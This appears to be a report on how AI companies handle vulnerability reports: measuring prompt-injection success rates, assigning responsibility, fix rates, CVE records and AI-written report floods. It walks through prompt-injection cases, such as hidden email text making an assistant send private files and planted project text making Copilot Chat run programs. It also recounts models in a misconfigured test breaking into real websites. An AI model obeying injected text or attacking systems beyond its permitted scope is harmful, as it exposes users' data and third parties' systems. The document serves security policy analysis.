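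Reporting 12 successes in 50 tries is much more informative than saying the attack "sometimes works". If the tries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 13% to 38%, so the flaw would clearly be real but would almost certainly fall short of a 50% threshold. Smaller samples leave more doubt. When Johann Rehberger tested attacks on Claude Code five times each, the least successful worked three times, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. That shows the attack can work, but not whether it works at least half the time.

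The count should also start after the reporter has settled on a prompt. Somebody who tries 40 different prompts and stops at the first success has a 100% success rate for that prompt, but from only one try. Running the same prompt in a new series of tries, and counting the failures, would give a fairer estimate. The reporter should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as the assistant sending a particular file, because it is tempting to count near misses as successes afterwards.

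In its February 2025 policy, Anthropic asked reporters for steps to reproduce a vulnerability and material such as scripts, screenshots and recordings, but not for a success rate. The May 2026 policy also requires reporters to create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to the requests they send, to help Anthropic investigate and confirm reports. This may be more useful for rare events, because staff can presumably use these labels to find the original exchange in the company's logs. They could then confirm that the behavior happened once even if they never managed to repeat it, which would resolve part of the uncertainty that Brown and Jaycox describe.

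However, logs and transcripts may contain private information, such as the reporter's medical questions or, with an email assistant, messages from people who never agreed to share them. Removing those passages protects people but changes the input, so the flaw may no longer appear. In December 2024, Google planned to explore ways to collect the details it needs to reproduce flaws while maintaining users' privacy.

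The companies' rules also limit how much evidence a reporter can gather. Anthropic restricts how far researchers may exploit a flaw and tells them to avoid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", but it doesn't say whether 300 automated tries would be too many. Under Meta's *Terms & conditions*, somebody who accidentally reaches another person's data must stop any activity that might expose more, tell Meta what they saw, and delete the data. If they continue, they could lose Meta's legal protection.

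Researchers can often avoid this problem by using test accounts for both the attacker and the victim, with invented secrets in the victim's files. They can then repeat an email attack as often as needed without exposing anybody. Meta asks researchers to use test accounts. It allows a real one, with authorization, if the flaw won't appear otherwise, but not for automated testing. Test accounts suit the agent hijacking covered by OpenAI's 50% rule. They wouldn't help with a bug like the one that showed ChatGPT subscribers other people's payment details in 2023, because the researcher couldn't choose whose details appeared. For a leak like that, a responsible researcher would have to stop after one success, and the company would have to measure how often it happens.

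## Who must fix a flaw, and what gets fixed

Once staff can reproduce a flaw, they need to find somebody who can fix it. This was easy with curl's token leak, because the project had written the faulty code. When an assistant combines several makers' parts, more than one of them may be able to stop the same attack. If hidden text in an email makes the assistant send an attacker a private file, any of these people could have prevented the leak:

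- The team that trained the model could have made it less likely to follow instructions in an email.
- The product team could have made the assistant ask before sending a file, or blocked addresses that the user had never approved.
- The maker of the email connection could have removed the invisible text.
- The customer that set up the assistant, often an employer, could have denied it access to private files.
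- The user could have refused, if the assistant asked for approval.

Knowing how an attack works therefore doesn't settle who has to act. There is good reason to start with the company, because a change by the product team protects everyone who uses the assistant, while a careful user protects only one mailbox. That still leaves open which of the company's teams should act, and what happens when the user has switched off a safeguard.

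### How policies assign responsibility

OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both triage reports to the safety bounty, and OpenAI may move a report between the two programs depending on "scope and ownership". Someone who picks the wrong program doesn't have to resubmit, but the move can change the reward. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI decides who owns a flaw that both the model team and the product team could fix.

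Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy holds users responsible when they turn on automatic edits in Claude Code and other software runs an edited file. This is reasonable, since Anthropic can't control what other programs do. But a user who agrees to automatic edits is probably thinking of edits they asked for, not edits caused by a stranger's hidden text, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

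The policy also offers a $100 reward, at Anthropic's discretion, when a report leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation or coordinate a third party's fix for a vulnerability, rather than repair its own software.

That reward can be small next to the harm. In an earlier case, in October 2025, the researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that text posted on GitHub could make one of Anthropic's code-review tools leak secret keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, updated the security section of its documentation, and paid Guan $100. GitHub first dismissed a similar report about its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but later paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount for a flaw in a Gemini tool.

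A severity score of 9.4 is consistent with a $100 payment only if the score measures what an attacker could do and the payment depends on something else, such as how much Anthropic changed. In that case, people who report flaws have little reason to look for ones that a company is likely to handle with a warning, even serious ones.

Microsoft accepts more responsibility for code it didn't write. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes a policy called In Scope By Default, which rewards important research that Microsoft's older bounties didn't cover. The policy extends to some flaws in open-source and third-party code. This suits AI assistants, because a leaked email harms the customer in the same way whichever company wrote the faulty code.

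Google has become stricter about Android flaw reports and now concentrates on the parts of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that it maintains, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It still accepts reports of flaws in parts that others maintain if the reporter has concrete proof that an attacker could exploit them on Android or on Google's devices.

### Tenable's report about Copilot Chat

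By July 2025 Tenable had found that text planted in a project's files could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, run a program and send data to an attacker. Several parties could be held responsible for the flaw. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, made the assistant, and Microsoft made the editor it ran in. Anthropic made the model Tenable used in its test. The user had opened the project and might also have to approve some of the assistant's actions.

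Tenable had trouble finding someone to accept the report. According to the timeline in its advisory, *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable asked GitHub for a contact on July 9 and tried again through HackerOne on July 15. GitHub replied that it required vulnerability reports to go through HackerOne's portal, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6, Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public, with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft opened a case that day, four weeks after Tenable's first message.

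Tenable caused part of the next delay. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video on August 6 and again on August 12, but Tenable didn't see the messages until September 4 and sent a video on September 10. On October 3, Microsoft decided that the flaw was not a security vulnerability, because the behavior matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the editor feature that lets users choose whether to trust a folder's contents.

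Tenable's advisory lists no fix. Tenable reproduced the behavior again on October 20, and two days later Microsoft replied that it was sharing the data with its engineers.

Microsoft reasonably argues that somebody who trusts a folder has already allowed the software in it to run, so an attacker who controls the folder can do damage without an AI assistant. But the user may not realize that the assistant can take instructions from the folder's text. Tenable adds that people may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them. Like Anthropic's rule on automatic edits, Microsoft's decision relies on a choice the user made before the attack, and that choice is good evidence of consent only if the user knew what it allowed.

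### One test vendor and four AI companies

A supplier can also be responsible for a flaw that affects several AI companies at once. Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that in some of these tests, its models were instructed to attack a simulated target and operated as though they had no internet access. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, so they did have access, and one model broke into a real website that it apparently treated as part of the simulation.

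*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May 2026. Irregular says it told the AI companies involved in late July, and OpenAI gives the date as July 29. Anthropic published its account on July 30, and OpenAI followed on August 4. Meta had confirmed a similar incident by August 7, when Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) appeared. Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, and Irregular then confirmed that all four AI companies' incidents came from the same issue.

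According to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, Anthropic alerted Irregular that Claude might have reached the internet, while Meta learned of its own incident from Irregular.

Irregular had to correct the test environment, and OpenAI promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers. The review covers who approves internet access, how testers isolate and monitor a model, when they must stop a test, and how they report an incident. Constantin sees what happened more as a failure of supplier management than as evidence of what the models can do. That is a fair account of the internet connection, but OpenAI could also train its models to stop when a target might be real, which would help the next time a supplier makes a mistake.

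In its own review, published in August, Irregular left the number of incidents unclear, arguing that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Both counts are useful, since an engineer assigning the repair needs to know how many causes there are and somebody warning the victims needs to know how many organizations the models attacked.

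Woodward also complained that Irregular did not say who was responsible for its corrective measures. Irregular gave several explanations for why a fictional target shared a name with a real one: staff oversight, the real site's obscurity, and the possibility that new sites appear after someone designs a test. Each explanation calls for a different fix. Irregular proposed to keep rechecking its tests, which Woodward said would directly address only the problem of new sites.

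It was also unclear who was responsible for warning the victims. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations itself, and two of them had not noticed the activity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that the affected third parties had been notified, but did not say by whom. There was no outside coordinator to arrange a joint announcement, so for seven weeks people read about what looked like separate failures.

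### How many reports lead to a fix

Companies publish few figures about what happens to reports, and the figures they do publish measure different things.

| Company | What it counted | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reports about generative AI, and the share that led to improvements | More than 150; about one in six | First year or so, to March 2025 |
| Google | Rewards paid through its AI program | More than $890,000 | 2025 |
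| OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities it rewarded | 409 | April 2023 to March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Reports eligible for a reward, across all products | 2,531 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Flaws it reported to open-source projects, and how many the projects patched | 5,087; 629 | November 2025 to November 2026 |

Google's one-in-six figure is the closest thing to a fix rate for AI products. Brown and Jaycox first gave it, and Google (2025) repeated it three months later. The total presumably includes mistakes, duplicates and reports outside the program's scope, so the figure doesn't mean that Google ignored five real flaws for every one it fixed. AI Directory cites a HackerOne figure that only about 25% of the reports on HackerOne's platform describe real vulnerabilities, so one in six may not be unusually low.

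The rate for Google's cloud products program appears higher, but it is not directly comparable to the AI figure. In the program's first five months, Google triaged more than 400 reports and recorded more than 200 distinct vulnerabilities, or about half. Google has not necessarily fixed every vulnerability it recorded, while the AI figure counts reports that led to a change.

Google's later figures are mostly about money. It had paid a little over $55,000 for generative AI reports by March 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* gives a total for the AI program that year about sixteen times as large. This is weak evidence that Google fixed sixteen times as many flaws, because inviting skilled people to one event can change the total a great deal. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that produced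 more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI has given 409 rewards. That averages about twelve a month, but it doesn't show how many reports OpenAI received or how long the repairs took. It is also very little evidence about model-behavior flaws, because the security bounty excluded most of them.

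Microsoft's total is hard to compare with those of earlier years. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) attributes part of the rise to Microsoft accepting more kinds of target. A company can report more successful submissions just because it has broadened its rules.

In the last row of the table, Anthropic is the outsider sending reports rather than the company receiving them. In its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that its models found in other people's open-source software. These are ordinary software flaws whose owners are known, yet the projects had patched only about 12% of them by November 2, 2026. This is partly because Anthropic had sent some reports only days earlier, and had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, so some may be wrong. But outside firms confirmed 94% of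 the findings they reviewed, so many reported flaws must be real and still unpatched.

A low fix rate is poor evidence that flaws in AI products are unusually hard to repair, because volunteers who maintain free software can be slow to patch even a faulty line of code that someone has pointed out.

None of these counts shows whether a repair lasted. For a flaw in model behavior, "fixed" might mean that engineers removed the cause, added a filter that a reworded prompt gets past, or published a warning. Counting the reports with each outcome separately would be more useful.

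### Which flaws leave a public record

Someone checking whether a company has already seen a flaw can start by searching the CVE list, but many AI flaws will not be there. OpenAI's November 2025 CVE policy excludes several kinds of flaw, and the case for excluding them is stronger for some than for others.

The policy gives no reason for leaving out jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behavior, but OpenAI could rely on NVIDIA's argument about discrete, fixable weaknesses. Because of the omission, later researchers can't look up whether a jailbreak is new or whether an old one has returned in the latest model. OpenAI could publish a jailbreak's effect, the affected model, the date and whether the company had acted, while keeping the working prompts secret. CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks is a partial precedent.

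Customers lose little when most flaws on OpenAI's own servers get no CVE identifier, because an identifier would not help them decide what to update. Researchers lose more, because the old version of an online service disappears when the company replaces it, and a written record may be the only evidence left. If the flaw is in a program that people download, a researcher can usually get the old version and compare it with the new one. A company can still publish a flaw that it fixes on its own servers, as Microsoft did when it gave EchoLeak a CVE.

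The policy also excludes misconfigurations. A wrong setting on one server may not matter to anyone else, but if many customers have made the same mistake, a public notice could help them find it. The policy covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so readers can't tell from the CVE list how many flaws the company finds itself.

Flaws in software that users install are more likely to leave a public record. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists several for Claude Code, including one that let the program read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. That flaw got a public notice even though exploiting it reliably involved prompt injection, meaning an attacker had to get untrusted text into Claude Code.

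The three GitHub tools that Guan tested also run on customers' projects, but The Next Web reports that none of the companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Even if a company privately paid the researcher who reported a flaw, people who kept an old version might never learn that it was unsafe, because vulnerability scanners would have no published record to match.

A warning in the documentation can even get a CVE entry rejected. BeyondMachines reported a severity of 9.8 for CVE-2026-35022, which covered ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's commands. The numbering authority that issued the identifier later rejected it. Vulners reproduces the reason, which is that Claude Code's help text already warned people to use the relevant mode only in folders they trust. Later researchers can find that reason in the rejected entry and dispute it, which they can't do when a company closes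 a report in private.

Anthropic may now make more of these decisions itself. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the company became a CVE Numbering Authority on July 28, 2026.

### The surge of AI-written reports

Companies may also be slow or strict because they have too many reports to read. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty the next month. Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of imaginary or unimportant bugs, according to Keverenge (2026), *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, and in October it stopped accepting one kind of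 report.

Real vulnerabilities add to the workload as well as bad reports, because engineers have to fix them. According to AI Directory's account of HackerOne's figures, submissions rose 76% in the year to March, while the share that were real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25%. If that is right, the number of real vulnerabilities reported also rose by about 76%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of new high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before April.

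HackerOne said it paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, because the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the statement.

An overloaded team has good reason to avoid reports about models, because the flaws can take hundreds of tries to reproduce and any of several teams may be responsible for fixing them. Workload could therefore lead to slow answers and narrow rules even if nobody at the company had a firm view about what counts as a vulnerability.

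This probably doesn't explain the main exclusions, because Google and OpenAI both left jailbreaks out of their bounties in 2023, well before the surge. Google's rate of one in six also dates from 2024. In 2025, Tenable spent most of its first two months looking for the right channel and missing Microsoft's messages, though a long queue could explain the three weeks Microsoft then took to decide.

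The reasons companies gave for refusing reports also point to something other than workload. Microsoft told John Russell that the Copilot findings crossed no security boundary, and Anthropic told Johann Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. A perfectly written report would have met the same objections. But a busy reviewer might give such a reason to close a difficult case quickly, as may have happened when Anthropic wrongly rejected Rehberger's report in October 2025.

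Workload is a much better explanation for the evidence that companies now demand, since these demands all move work from the company to the reporter. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports written by AI and requires reporters to validate every vulnerability themselves. For Chrome, Google now prefers a short report with a test case that helps its staff "validate and route the issue", and for Android it strongly encourages reporters to propose a patch. OpenAI introduced its 50% reproduction rule in the same month as Bugcrowd's surge, though OpenAI didn't connect the two.

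But a surge in reports doesn't force a company to accept fewer kinds of flaw. OpenAI opened its safety bounty in that same month, and Microsoft broadened its rules during a year of record submissions. Apple instead limited the number of reports, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The security company Bynario reached Apple's limit after filing 50 bugs in three weeks. It then used AI to find a serious macOS flaw that it couldn't report quickly. Apple contacted Bynario directly and fixed the flaw.
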